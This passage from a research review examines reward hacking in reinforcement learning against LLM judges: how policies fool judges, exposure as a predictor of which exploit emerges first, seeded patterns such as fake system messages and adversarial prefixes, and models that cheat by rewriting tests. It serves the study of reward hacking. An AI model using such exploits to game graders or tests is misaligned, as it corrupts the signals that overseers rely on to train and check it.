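| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 49.4 | 0.374 | 0.873 | 44.8 | 0.414 |
| Llama 3B | 0.762 | 18.7 | 0.834 | 0.697 | 34.4 | 0.802 |
| Llama 8B | 0.842 | 23.0 | 0.673 | – | – | – |
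| OLMo-2 1B | 0.759 | 12.9 | 0.989 | – | – | – |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.829 | 17.2 | 0.853 | – | – | – |
| Qwen3 0.6B | – | – | – | 0.702 | 18.0 | 0.980 |

The policies fooled most of these judges within a few dozen steps. Only the Qwen 7B judge took much longer to fool, and even it eventually accepted about half of all wrong answers.

### Pairs chosen in advance

Wang defined the gap as the judge's AUC minus the policy's accuracy, both in log-odds. The gap account predicts a later onset and a lower plateau when the gap is larger. Before training any policy against the 3B Qwen judge, Wang picked two pairs of cells in which the weaker judge had the larger gap.

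| Policy and Qwen judge | Gap | Onset at 0.5 | Onset at 0.3 | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1: 0.5B policy, 3B judge | 2.40 | 25.8 | 17.4 | 0.816 |
| Pair 1: 1.5B policy, 7B judge | 1.49 | 89.9 | 44.8 | 0.414 |
| Pair 2: 0.5B policy, 1.5B judge | 1.76 | 19.4 | 14.0 | 0.975 |
| Pair 2: 1.5B policy, 3B judge | 0.99 | 37.0 | 22.5 | 0.654 |

Both pairs contradict the gap account. In the first pair, *h* crossed the 0.5 threshold 3.5 times sooner under the judge with the larger lead, and the 0.3 threshold 2.6 times sooner. The 3.5 figure is less trustworthy because 0.5 is just above the level *h* usually reached under the 7B judge, so a run with that judge could stay below the threshold for a long time or never cross it. However, the 0.5 comparison was planned in advance, while Wang added the 0.3 and plateau comparisons after seeing most of the results.

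The first pair also gives a rough idea of how much more the judge's skill must count than the policy's. In log-odds, the 3B judge was 0.24 behind the 7B judge, while the 0.5B policy was 1.16 behind the 1.5B policy. If the outcome depends linearly on both skills, the weaker judge can outweigh the weaker policy only if a unit of judge skill counts nearly five times as much as a unit of policy skill. That doesn't fit a strict gap account, in which the two count equally, but it does fit an account in which the policy's skill matters a little. This assumes that accuracy on maths problems is a fair measure of a policy's skill at getting wrong answers accepted, which nobody has shown.

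### Splitting the variance

Four of the judges were paired with both policies, giving a balanced grid of eight cells. Wang does not divide up the grid's variance, but the method used on the invented grid also works on the values in the table. The last column applies that method to the gap itself, and its shares would match the outcome's if the outcome were a linear function of the gap.

| Source | Plateau | Log of onset at 0.3 | The gap itself |
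|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 96% | 85% | 28% |
| Policy | 1% | 7% | 72% |
| Interaction | 3% | 8% | under 1% |

These shares overstate how much the judge matters in general, because the two policies are small models from one family. A wider range of policies would probably account for a larger share. With only two policies, the calculation used for EvalDetectBench's six judges gives the variance between policies a 95% interval from about a fifth of the estimate to a thousand times it. Each cell has only two to four runs, so part of the interaction is noise. Every run also used the same set of grade-school maths problems.

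The first objection applies less to the comparison with the last column, because that comparison uses the same two policies. They differ a lot in accuracy, so the gap account predicts a large policy share, but the observed share is tiny. Measuring the gap by parameter counts lowers the prediction from 72% to about 50%, which is still far too high. The policy's small effect is also in the wrong direction, since the larger policy reached onset about 27% later on average and its average plateau was 0.04 lower.

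Some of these figures depend on the onset threshold. At 0.5, the judge's share of the variation in log onset rises to 91% and the policy's falls to about 0.1%, but only because the policy's effects under different judges cancel out. The larger policy reached onset sooner under the 7B judge, in 90 steps against 192, but later under the other three. Under Wang's pre-registered rule, the 7B result counted as a real policy effect. Wang rejected that conclusion, rightly it seems, because the two policies have nearly the same onset under that judge when the threshold is 0.3.

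### What twelve cells cannot settle

Across all 12 cells, the rank correlation between plateau and judge AUC was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. The correlation between plateau and gap was −0.30, and its interval included zero. Onset also correlated more strongly with AUC (0.51) than with the gap (0.15), but neither correlation was clearly different from zero.

Wang nevertheless states that 12 cells cannot formally separate the two accounts. The interval for the difference between the two correlations is −0.95 to 0.00 for plateau and 0.00 to 0.91 for onset. The gap is the judge's AUC in log-odds minus a constant for each policy, so the contrast depends on a single comparison between a 0.5B model and a 1.5B model. Cells that share a judge or a policy are also not independent, so the true intervals are wider than the reported ones.

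The grid also barely covers the case where the gap account is most worrying, when the judge is weaker than the policy. Its one smaller judge, the 0.6B Qwen3 model, solved 58.5% of the problems, about as many as the 1.5B policy. Wang compared it with the 1.5B Qwen2.5 judge and found almost identical plateaus, but both were so close to 1 that a difference would hardly have shown. Onset differed by one step (18 against 17). The comparison gives no sign of a gap effect, but it is a weak test because the two judges also come from different generations of Qwen and used different prompt formats.

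### Judge skill is more than size

Within each family, the larger judge had the lower plateau. But the three judges of 7–8B, all facing the 0.5B policy, had plateaus of 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo-2. Someone choosing a judge by size alone could therefore get either the best result in the study or one of the poor ones. (Kenton and colleagues also saw faster hacking after weakening a frozen judge, but with one policy that fits either account.)

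AUC ranks these three judges correctly, but it is not a complete guide either. The Llama 3B judge had nearly the same AUC as the weakest Qwen2.5 judge, but its plateau was close to that of the 3B Qwen judge. On the larger policy's answers, the 0.6B Qwen3 judge and the Llama 3B judge had almost equal AUCs, but the Qwen3 judge failed in 18 steps and the Llama judge in 34.

Wang screened eight other measurements that a developer could take before training, looking for a better predictor. The best one mainly reflected how spread out a judge's scores were. Wang fixed its predictions before training the 0.5B policy against three new judges, the Llama 8B and both OLMo-2 models. The new measure ordered two of the three pairs of judges correctly, and AUC ordered all three. A random guess would rank three judges correctly one time in six, so this is only mild support for AUC.

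### What the policies learned

None of the 12 cells showed an average accuracy gain above 4 percentage points on new problems. Accuracy fell sharply under weak judges. For the smaller policy, it dropped from 33% to 9% with the 1.5B Qwen judge and to 2% with the 1B OLMo-2 judge.

The larger policy improved when Wang used the gold label as the reward, so its failure to improve under the judges can be attributed to their scores. The smaller policy gained only 2.2 points from the gold label, with an interval that included zero. For that policy, the training recipe may have been too weak or too short to teach any maths.

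A developer tracking accuracy on the training answers would have seen no warning sign, because it rose in 11 of the 12 cells. The smaller policy's accuracy rose from 23% to 47% whether it was trained with the 7B judge or the gold label. In the cells Wang checked, most of the rise came from answers becoming less random. Unlikely wordings became rarer in the training samples, but the policy's most likely answer was right about as often as before.

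The exploits look like ordinary mistakes. In a sample of 220 answers that the judges accepted but the program marked wrong, the first error was a wrong plan in 127, faulty arithmetic in 54 and a misread quantity in 28. Arithmetic slips were no more common under weaker judges. Except under the 0.6B judge, the wrong answers that passed were shorter than those that failed, so the policies were not simply padding their work.

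Exploits against the 1.5B Qwen judge transferred poorly to Wang's Llama 3B judge. The fooled fraction was 0.05 for the smaller policy and −0.18 for the larger. The negative value means that Llama accepted fewer of these answers than of the policy's original mistakes. Exploits from the 3B and 7B runs gave fractions from 0.07 to 0.36, though the higher values include some correct answers that the program had misread.

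The weakest judge eventually accepted almost anything, so training against it put little pressure on policies to produce mistakes that would convince other judges. Zhou's replication with Gemma-3-12B fits this explanation. In two self-play runs where the policy had learned to exploit the Gemma judge, the false-positive rate of a separate Qwen3-4B judge rose from 0.35 to 0.62 and 0.64. In a run without exploits, it stayed at 0.31. Training against a stronger judge may therefore lead to fewer exploits, but ones that work on more judges.

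### Larger policies

The main weakness of the evidence so far is that the policies are small. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used policies of up to 32B parameters. Their judges checked answers to medical and science questions against a *rubric*, a list of criteria written for each question. A panel of three stronger models from different companies stood in for the gold label. Every 25 training steps, the researchers counted the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met but the whole panel rejected.

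With GPT-4o-mini as the judge on medical questions, that share rose from 39% to 65% for a 7B policy. It started near the same level for the 14B and 32B policies and also rose by about 25 points. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B judging the 7B policy, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Using a stronger judge therefore changed the share far more than increasing the policy's size from 7B to 32B did.

The researchers did not train the two larger policies against the strong judge, though, so the study cannot show whether a 32B policy could have gamed a judge that a 7B policy couldn't. They also ran each setting only once.

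The judges' error rates before training understated the difference between them. On the untrained policy's medical answers, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3% of criteria, about twice GPT-OSS-120B's 4.8%. Across the training runs, GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many incorrect credits as GPT-OSS-120B.

Even the strong judge could not make up for poor rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from before and after training with that judge. The panel preferred the trained policy on 86% of medical prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original policy on 78% when it did not. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and the trained policy had learned to write long answers that mentioned a great deal. Neither account of judge hacking covers this kind of failure, because the judge was applying its instructions fairly well.

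*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that larger policies hacked less, which is again the opposite of what the gap account predicts for a fixed reward. The hacking rate also fell with better reward design, and was lowest, at 11.9%, for the 32B policy with the better reward.

### Stories instead of sums

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) varied the sizes of both the policy and the judge over a wider range, using Qwen3 policies of 0.6B to 8B and Qwen3 judges of 0.6B to 14B. In each round, a policy wrote two short stories for a prompt, the judge picked the better one, and the researchers trained the policy on these choices with direct preference optimisation. A 32B judge trained on Reddit votes supplied the gold label, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of the story pairs set aside for testing.

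The researchers built two kinds of judge. *Answer-only* judges gave a verdict immediately, while *reasoning* judges wrote out their thinking first. The outcome was the policy's Elo rating, based on wins and losses as decided by the 32B judge. A straight-line fit to each policy's five best ratings gives these gains:

| Judge type | Elo gain per doubling of the policy | Elo gain per doubling of the judge |
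|---|---|---|
| Answer-only | 176 | 136 |
| Reasoning | 119 | 116 |

A gain of 136 points means winning about 69% of comparisons with the earlier version. Increasing the judge's size continued to help even after the judge was larger than the policy. With answer-only judges and a 4B policy, the 14B judge gave the best result.

The policy appears to matter at least as much as the judge here, but this does not necessarily contradict Wang's result because the studies measure different things. Elo measures how good the stories are according to the gold judge, and a larger model writes better stories even before it is trained against a judge. The 176 points combine that advantage with whatever the larger policy gained or lost by gaming its judge. Wang's fooled fraction counts only wrong answers that pass, so being right more often does not directly improve it. A policy could therefore have a large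 effect on quality and none on exploits.

The design also limits the conclusions. Raychev and colleagues varied the judge's size only with a 4B policy, and the policy's size only with a 4B judge, so they did not test combinations such as an 8B policy with a 14B judge. Each kind of judge has eight cells. The fit explains 95% of the variation in the 16 cells it was fitted to, but it uses six coefficients. It also assumes that a larger judge helps every policy equally, which this design cannot test.

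There are hints that this assumption fails. An 8B policy with a 4B answer-only judge reached a rating of 1,645, while a 4B policy with an 8B answer-only judge reached 1,513. With reasoning judges, the same swap raised the rating from 1,402 to 1,488.

### The best evidence for a gap

With a 4B reasoning judge, the two smallest policies in Raychev and colleagues' study kept improving until near the end of training, at about step 460. The 4B policy peaked around step 320 and the 8B policy around step 130. This is the pattern that the gap account predicts, in which stronger policies find a judge's weaknesses sooner. In a 4B run where the researchers compared both ratings, the training judge's rating of the policy kept rising after step 320, from 1,808 to 1,972, while the gold judge's fell from 803 to 501. (The two scales are separate, so only the directions are comparable.)

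The evidence is still thin. Each setting was run only once, and the researchers say the curves do not identify a cause. The decline also depended on the kind of judge. With a 4B answer-only judge, the 8B policy didn't peak until step 450.

Neither account easily explains that contrast. On a fixed set of story pairs, the reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge more often than the answer-only judge did. If this agreement measures skill, the reasoning judge was stronger and had the smaller disadvantage against the 8B policy. Under both accounts, it should then have lasted longer than the answer-only judge.

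### Accurate judges that make poor rewards

The same reversal appeared in most of the study. Reasoning judges were more accurate at every size, but in seven of eight matched settings the answer-only judge produced the policy with the higher peak Elo. The average advantage was 126 points. Training a reasoning judge for longer could also make it less useful. One judge's agreement with the gold judge rose from 79.2% to 82.3% of pairs with further training, but the earlier version produced the better policy.

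Raychev and colleagues explain that this can happen because a fixed test counts all errors equally and uses stories written by people, whereas during training some of the judge's errors change the policy much more than others.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found a similar mismatch on general instructions. They used GPT-OSS-120B as the gold judge and trained Qwen3 models to imitate its scores. Two of the resulting reasoning judges agreed with it almost equally, at 85.9 and 86.0 on a scale where 100 is perfect. Policies trained against the first kept improving by the gold judge's scores, while those trained against the second improved only by their own judge's scores.

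In that study, Liu and colleagues trained three policies of 4B to 8B parameters against non-reasoning judges of 1.7B to 14B. Larger judges generally led to a higher peak and a later decline, but every policy ended up badly over-optimised.

Reasoning judges did better in Liu and colleagues' experiments, while answer-only judges did better in Raychev and colleagues'. In both studies, the better kind of judge was the one that resembled the gold judge. Liu and colleagues' gold judge reasons before it scores, and their successful judges were trained on its written reasoning. The 86.0 judge was not, and it failed. Raychev and colleagues' gold judge gives only a verdict, and they raise the possibility that it shares preferences with the answer-only judges.

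Some of the measured success may be gaming that the gold judge also missed. Liu and colleagues read the outputs of their best-scoring policy and found that it had learned to mislead the gold judge too. Raychev and colleagues found that 94% of the stories from one highly rated policy began with the same line. When they asked a different, larger Qwen model to compare the best stories from the two kinds of training, it preferred the answer-only story in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance.

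## Predicting a single exploit from both sides

A judge with a low average false-positive rate can still accept every instance of one kind of mistake. Predicting which pattern a policy will exploit first requires measuring both how often the policy produces each pattern and how often the judge accepts it.

### Counting rewarded answers

Training can't reinforce a pattern that the policy never produces, or one that the judge always rejects. A pattern's *propensity*, *u*, is the share of the policy's answers that show it before training against the judge begins. If the judge accepts the pattern at a false-positive rate *f*, the chance that any one answer is a rewarded exploit of this type is *u* × *f*. This product is the pattern's *exposure*. With *N* answers per training step,

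expected rewarded exploits per step = *N* × *u* × *f*.

In a step of 256 answers, a pattern that makes up 2% of them and passes the judge 60% of the time earns about 3.1 rewards on average. A pattern that always passes, but that the policy produces only once in a thousand answers, earns about 0.26. The policy is therefore rewarded far more often for the first pattern, even though the second exploits a worse weakness in the judge.

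If any pattern takes hold after roughly the same number of rewards, the one with the highest exposure should get there first.

### Fourteen patterns in a Latin square

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* tested this prediction with 14 types of answer that contain no real maths. Some consist only of symbols or gibberish, some imitate a system message, and others assert that the answer is correct. The seven judges saw the right answer to each problem and only had to compare the given answer with it. To measure false-positive rates, the researchers gave every judge a fixed example of each type on 471 problems.

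The policy, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, produced these patterns by itself in only 19 of 174,760 answers, so even a judge that accepted them all would have rewarded fewer than 0.03 per step. The researchers therefore *seeded* the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples.

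Suppose the patterns with the largest dose had also been the ones the judges liked best. Nobody could then have said which of the two mattered. A *Latin square* avoids this by rotating the doses:

| | Group A (5 patterns) | Group B (5 patterns) | Group C (4 patterns) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | 0.3% | 1.2% | 4.0% |
| Second policy | 1.2% | 4.0% | 0.3% |
| Third policy | 4.0% | 0.3% | 1.2% |

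Every dose appears once in each row and once in each column. A given pattern is therefore rare in one policy and common in another, while the judge's treatment of it stays the same.

The experiment had 36 main runs. Four judges each trained the three policies on easy and hard problems separately, for 24 core runs. Three more judges, which the researchers held back to test the predictions, used only hard problems, for 9 runs. The other 3 runs used an unseeded policy. A pattern counted as exploited once wrong but accepted answers of its type had risen by 5 percentage points in two consecutive tests.

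### Which pattern came first

The policy exploited at least one pattern in 12 of the 36 runs. The researchers had calculated every exposure before training.

| Predictor | First exploit named correctly, out of 12 | AUROC, core runs |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 | 0.937 |
| Propensity alone | 2 | 0.847 |
| Judge's accuracy | – | 0.379 |

The AUROC is the same statistic as judge AUC, but here it is used to evaluate the predictor. It is the chance that an exploited pattern scores higher than an unexploited one. The false-positive rate alone does well on this measure, probably because many of the patterns almost never pass the judges and are easy to rule out. Exposure helps more in choosing among the patterns that do pass. In five of the 12 runs, the first exploit had neither the highest propensity nor the highest false-positive rate.

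Exposure also predicted the timing of onset. The researchers' fitted curve puts onset at about step 138 for a pattern that starts with 2 rewards per step, and at about step 67 for one that starts with 4. No pattern that started below 1.92 rewards per step reached onset within the 300 steps.

The 12-out-of-12 result is narrower evidence than it appears, because all 12 runs started from the same three seeded policies. The separate test of the seeding dose also fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.056). Across the core runs, the policy exploited the pattern in none of 112 run-and-pattern combinations at the lowest dose, 2 of 112 at the middle dose and 7 of 112 at the highest.

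Qwen3.6-35B, one of the held-back judges, had a single large weakness. It accepted single-symbol answers on 84.7% of problems and almost nothing else. The researchers predicted that the policy with the least of that pattern would show no exploit, and it showed none.

### A product on a log scale

Seeding strings made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs, which is far from normal practice. The researchers therefore ran six more runs with only two patterns each, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose each pair so that exposure and one of its two factors would predict different winners. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in all six runs, and each onset fell within the window the researchers had recorded in advance, though always before its centre. The table shows one of the two runs for each pair, with the winner's figure first.

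| Winner and rival | Propensity | False-positive rate | Rewards per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial prefix, answer explanation | 2.1%, 0.6% | 61%, 90% | 3.3, 1.4 |
| Empty symbols, reasoning opener | 2.5%, 0.7% | 69%, 86% | 4.3, 1.5 |
| Answer explanation, fake system message | 1.4%, 1.9% | 90%, 30% | 3.2, 1.4 |

(An adversarial prefix claims authority for the answer, an answer explanation asserts that it is correct without working it out, and a reasoning opener starts to reason and then stops.)

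Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the winner's lead splits into a part from propensity and a part from acceptance. In base 2, each unit is a doubling.

| Winner | Lead from propensity | Lead from acceptance | Total lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial prefix | +1.9 | −0.6 | +1.3 |
| Empty symbols | +1.9 | −0.3 | +1.6 |
| Answer explanation | −0.4 | +1.6 | +1.2 |

In the four runs with the first two pairs, the winning exploit had 3.6 to 5.6 times its rival's propensity, which outweighed its lower acceptance. In the two runs with the third pair, acceptance determined the winner. The first and third pairs used the same judge, which accepted answer explanations 90% of the time in both. That was enough for answer explanations to beat the fake system message in the third pair, but in the first they lost to a pattern that the policy produced far more often.

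Percentages are a poor way to express these leads. In the first row, propensity would get 143% of the credit and acceptance −43%, which don't make sense as shares, and both figures depend on which rival is used.

Without a rival exploit for comparison, the split depends on an arbitrary baseline. The adversarial prefix had a propensity of 2.1% and a false-positive rate of 61%. If the baseline is a policy that always produces the prefix and a judge that always accepts it, propensity accounts for 89% of the shortfall in log exposure. If the baseline is a propensity of 1% and a false-positive rate of 10%, propensity accounts for only 29% of the increase. Both figures are correct, because exposure is the product of the two rates and a product has no unique percentage split. Reducing either rate to zero removes all of the exposure.

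The log scale solves one problem with the earlier two-by-two tables, where the propensity part depended on whether the policy or the judge changed first. On the log scale, that part is the same in either order, because the logarithm of a pure product is a sum with no interaction term.

These runs can't show which side matters more in ordinary training, because the researchers chose the doses. They also don't prove that the two sides should be weighted equally, because any weight on log propensity from 0.46 to 1.66 times the weight on the log false-positive rate would have correctly predicted every winner in the 12 main runs with an exploit.

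### The more accurate verifier

Thirteen of the 14 patterns came from *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on maths problems. A program compared each answer with the correct one. A model then judged the answers that the program rejected, since programs often miss correct answers in an unusual format.

The researchers tried a 1.5-billion-parameter model as the second judge, both before and after fine-tuning it to verify answers. Among answers the program had rejected, fine-tuning raised the share of accepted answers that were correct from 68% to 73%, and the share of correct answers accepted from 49% to 62%. But only the fine-tuned judge failed. From about step 450, the policy earned rewards from it with single symbols or gibberish, and the policy's accuracy eventually collapsed. The best average score was 55.6 with the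 fine-tuned judge, 57.3 with the original and 55.0 with the program alone.

The original judge was not robust either. In a separate test, it accepted answers made of empty symbols 23.6% of the time, compared with 29.5% for the fine-tuned version. Huang and colleagues suggested that their policy was not strong enough to exploit the original judge.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* offers a more specific explanation. It trained the same starting policies against both judges, so the two runs in each pair started out equally likely to produce each exploit. The fine-tuned judge accepted one symbol on 63% of problems, while the original accepted it on 13%. Averaging over several symbols had hidden most of this difference. For a reasoning opener, the rates were 61% and 37%. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one, the one run in which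 a pattern started above 1.92 rewards per step.

Some of the difference may come from the judges' prompts, because only the fine-tuned judge saw the question. Nobody measured how often Huang and colleagues' policy produced each pattern, so their explanation could still be partly right.

Judge accuracy did not predict the exploit because accuracy tests use ordinary answers. On 1,000 such answers, the fine-tuned judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.979 and the original judge 0.933. A pattern that appears 19 times in 174,760 answers would rarely appear in a test of that size. Judge AUC may have predicted plateaus better in Wang's experiment because the exploits there were ordinary mistakes, which AUC does measure.

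Size didn't reliably predict a judge's robustness either. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the general 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model accepted these patterns 1.2% of the time on average, while the maths version of the same size accepted them 12.0% of the time. The most robust judges were the xVerify models, which give a verdict without writing reasoning. When one of them served as the second judge in training, its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. Huang and colleagues think written reasoning gives an exploit more text to steer. That is plausible, but the xVerify models were also trained specifically for the task, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

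### Blocking one pattern

If exposure is right, blocking the pattern a judge accepts most often may achieve nothing. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* imitated such a patch by repeating four of its runs with a rule that rejected one pattern.

In two runs, the rule blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, and the pattern that had won before won again. In the other two, the rule blocked the original winner, but another pattern took its place, and the first exploit came only 10 steps later in one run and 20 in the other.

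Exposure correctly predicted the winner in three of the four runs, propensity in two, and the false-positive rate in none. The researchers had chosen runs in which exposure and the false-positive rate predicted different winners, so these results are not a fair estimate of how often the false-positive rate would fail in general.

In the run where exposure predicted the wrong exploit, it predicted the fake system message. The judge accepted that message 30% of the time, but it already accepted 26% of all the policy's answers. Using the fake message was barely better than answering normally, so the incentive to produce it was weak.

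### Why hard problems matter

Because training scores each answer relative to its group, a reward is worth more when fewer of the other answers earn one. Suppose the judge accepts a share *q* of a group of eight answers, giving 1 to each accepted answer and 0 to the rest. An accepted answer's *advantage* is its lead over the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

advantage = √(7(1 − *q*) / (8*q*)).

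In a group of eight answers, a single accepted answer has an advantage of 2.47, but if seven are accepted, each has an advantage of only 0.35. An exploit therefore gets the largest advantage on problems the policy can't solve, where it may be the only accepted answer.

All 12 main runs with an exploit used hard problems, which the policy had originally solved once or twice in eight attempts. In the core runs, 7 of the 12 pairs that differed only in difficulty had an exploit only on the hard problems, and no pair had one only on the easy problems. On easy problems, even patterns that initially earned up to 9.4 rewards per step did not become exploits.

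Early in training, the judges vulnerable to these patterns accepted 19–23% of answers to hard problems and 61–67% of answers to easy ones. An accepted exploit was therefore worth about 2.6 times as much on the hard problems. The core judges accepted 14.7% of the patterns on each set. The hard and easy problems came partly from different collections, so difficulty may not fully explain the difference between the sets.

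A pattern that the judge accepts less often than the policy's average answer will lose ground in training. The researchers allowed for this with a score that multiplies propensity by the pattern's expected advantage:

*u*(*f* − *q*) / √(*q*(1 − *q*)).

Here *q* is the judge's initial acceptance rate across all answers. This score raised the AUROC on the core runs from 0.974 to 0.993, mainly because common patterns on easy problems scored low. It still predicted the wrong winner in the masked run where exposure had also failed.

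The formula accounts for an effect of the policy's skill that the capability gap leaves out. A policy that solves more problems has more honest answers in each group, so an exploit gains less. This may partly explain why Wang's larger policy reached onset slightly later on average.

### When a second exploit takes over

Exposure describes the policy at the start, so it predicts the first exploit but not what follows. In three of the four two-pattern runs where propensity had decided the winner, the policy began to exploit the rival pattern 10, 20 and 130 steps later, and by step 300 the rival had replaced the winner.

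Six runs across all the experiments had a second exploit, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first. The advantage formula suggests why. At the start, a judge accepts about 22% of answers, so patterns with false-positive rates of 61% and 90% both have a positive advantage on average. Once the first pattern fills most of each group, the average acceptance rate approaches 61%, so repeating it brings no advantage on average, while the second pattern still does.

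The rival exploit can replace the current one only if the policy still produces it. In one of the four runs, the policy had stopped producing the answer explanations, so it kept using the adversarial prefix even though the judge accepted the prefix less often.

Propensity therefore has the most influence on which exploit appears first, while acceptance has the most influence on which one lasts. Someone who examines only the finished policy could blame the judge's largest weakness for a problem that began with a smaller weakness.

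### Changing only the generator

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models a number puzzle to solve in code. A model could find a correct expression or cheat by changing the puzzle or the test. The test rewarded every successful cheat.

Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat. The researchers then fine-tuned the others on about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, 1.2% of which happened to contain cheating. During subsequent reinforcement learning, two of these models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, reached cheating rates of 80–90%. When the researchers removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B, its cheating rate stayed near zero.

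This supports the seeding result in more natural conditions, because nobody planted the cheating examples. The examples also influenced which kind of exploit the model used. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B rewrote the test, as o4-mini sometimes had. Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to cheat without fine-tuning, changed the puzzle's target number instead.

Khalifa and colleagues also varied the share of cheating examples in a set of 2,000. All three models tested began cheating earlier with shares of 10% and 20% than with 5%. Llama-3.2-3B reached a final cheating rate of about 80% whatever the share, while the two Qwen models reached lower final rates with the 5% share than with the larger ones. But the examples alone did not determine the outcome, since Llama-3.1-8B received the original mix, with 1.2% cheating examples, and hardly ever cheated afterwards.

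Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built known flaws into a judge. (This is not the Wang who crossed policies with judges.) Their test environment, CHERRL, adds a fixed bonus to an ordinary judge's score whenever an answer shows a chosen feature, such as self-praise or a particular format. They tried four features on each of two tasks, with the same bonus throughout. In six of the eight settings, the policy began exploiting the feature somewhere between step 68 and step 478. In the other two it never did, and the researchers suspect that the feature was too rare there.

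They linked onset to whether the feature tended to appear in good answers early in training. They measured this tendency with an odds ratio, where 1 means no association.

| Feature and task | Odds ratio | Onset |
|---|---|---|
| Self-praise, instructions | 0.53 | 478 |
| Self-praise, health | 0.57 | 460 |
| Format, instructions | 0.86 | 301 |
| Particular words, health | 0.91 | 91 |
| Blessing phrases, health | 1.02 | 68 |
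| Particular words, instructions | 1.09 | 116 |

A feature that often accompanies good answers can spread because training reinforces those answers, even before the bonus has much influence. Exposure does not account for this effect. The patterns in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* could not spread this way because they replaced the answer entirely. However, the odds ratio comes from only six runs and is not adjusted for how common each feature was, so it may partly reflect propensity.

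After onset, the required format spread more slowly than the other features. When Wang and colleagues asked the policy directly for each feature, it produced the format 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time. So a policy can discover a flaw and still lack the skill to use it consistently.

*CATCH* (2026) studied loopholes planted in coding tasks. According to *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, *CATCH* found that the initial propensity to hack and the difficulty of earning reward both affect when hacking starts.

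The effect of difficulty depends on whether an exploit replaces the real task or adds to it. In Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter model followed writing instructions and received an extra, hidden reward for using a certain word. The word appeared in half of the answers after 38 steps when the instructions were almost impossible to satisfy, after 47 to 51 steps when the model satisfied them from the start, and after 58 to 77 steps when it could improve gradually. Very easy tasks were risky because every answer earned the same reward for following the instructions, so only the hidden word changed the total reward. On the easy maths problems, by contrast, an exploit could earn no more than the correct answers around it.

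### Predictions without seeding

The strongest evidence for exposure comes from one small policy, 14 patterns the researchers already knew, and propensities they had raised artificially. A larger policy might find a pattern that no one has listed. The threshold of 1.92 rewards per step is also specific to that experiment. In a separate story-writing test, Prime Intellect rewarded a word that originally appeared in 0.16% of stories, or about 0.2 rewards per step with its batch of 128. By step 100, the word appeared in 48% of stories. Prime Intellect used a learning rate 100 times higher, which may explain much of the difference.

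The timing rule may not apply elsewhere either. One word that Prime Intellect tested started out 25 times as common as another (7.81% against 0.31%) but reached half of the stories only about four times as fast, in 11 steps instead of 45. The starting rates are also rough, since 0.16% and 0.31% would match one and two appearances in 640 stories.

Other training choices also shift the onset. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) examined 325 coding runs and found that a policy with a higher initial hacking rate sometimes took longer to reach widespread hacking. Sampling more answers per problem led to earlier hacking, which is consistent with the exposure formula. Putting the easy problems first also led to earlier hacking, perhaps because the hard problems were then grouped at the end, where few correct answers competed with the exploit.

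This is consistent with the exposure result. Patterns within one run share the same problems, order and learning rate, so exposure can rank them correctly even if those choices move every onset. To predict the timing across different training recipes, Deng and colleagues fitted a simulator to ten runs of a small model. For eight new recipes on a larger model, its predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five real runs of each recipe.

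Rare patterns remain hard to measure. If a pattern never appears in 4,000 sampled answers, its propensity is probably below 0.075%, but could be as low as zero. EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* describes an attempt to estimate such rates without waiting for the exploit to appear. The researchers started a model's reasoning with text that leads towards an exploit, counted how often the exploit followed, and adjusted for how unlikely the model was to write that text by itself.

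At the first checkpoint, this estimate of the exploit rate was about 100,000 times too low, but the trend over the first few checkpoints separated the types of exploit that later became common from those that didn't. This test was fairly easy because it mostly compared a model fine-tuned on exploits with models that weren't, and it involved no reinforcement learning.

The early estimates were too low because the researchers had looked for deliberate cheating. In 35 of the 56 exploits (62.5%) that EleutherAI observed at the third checkpoint, the model's reasoning contained no exploit-related words. In those cases, the model had reasoned normally and happened to write code that exploited the checker.

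## Jailbreak studies: attacker, target and scoring judge

Jailbreak results vary with the attacker, the target and the judge that scores the target's replies. The *attack success rate* is the share of harmful requests for which the judge labels an attempt successful. A high rate can result from a skilled attacker, a target with little resistance, or a judge that counts harmless replies as successes.

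Testing every attacker against every target can separate the attacker's effect from the target's. If one judge scores all the results, its errors stay mixed in with both effects, and measuring those errors requires a second judge or human labels.

### Six hundred pairs

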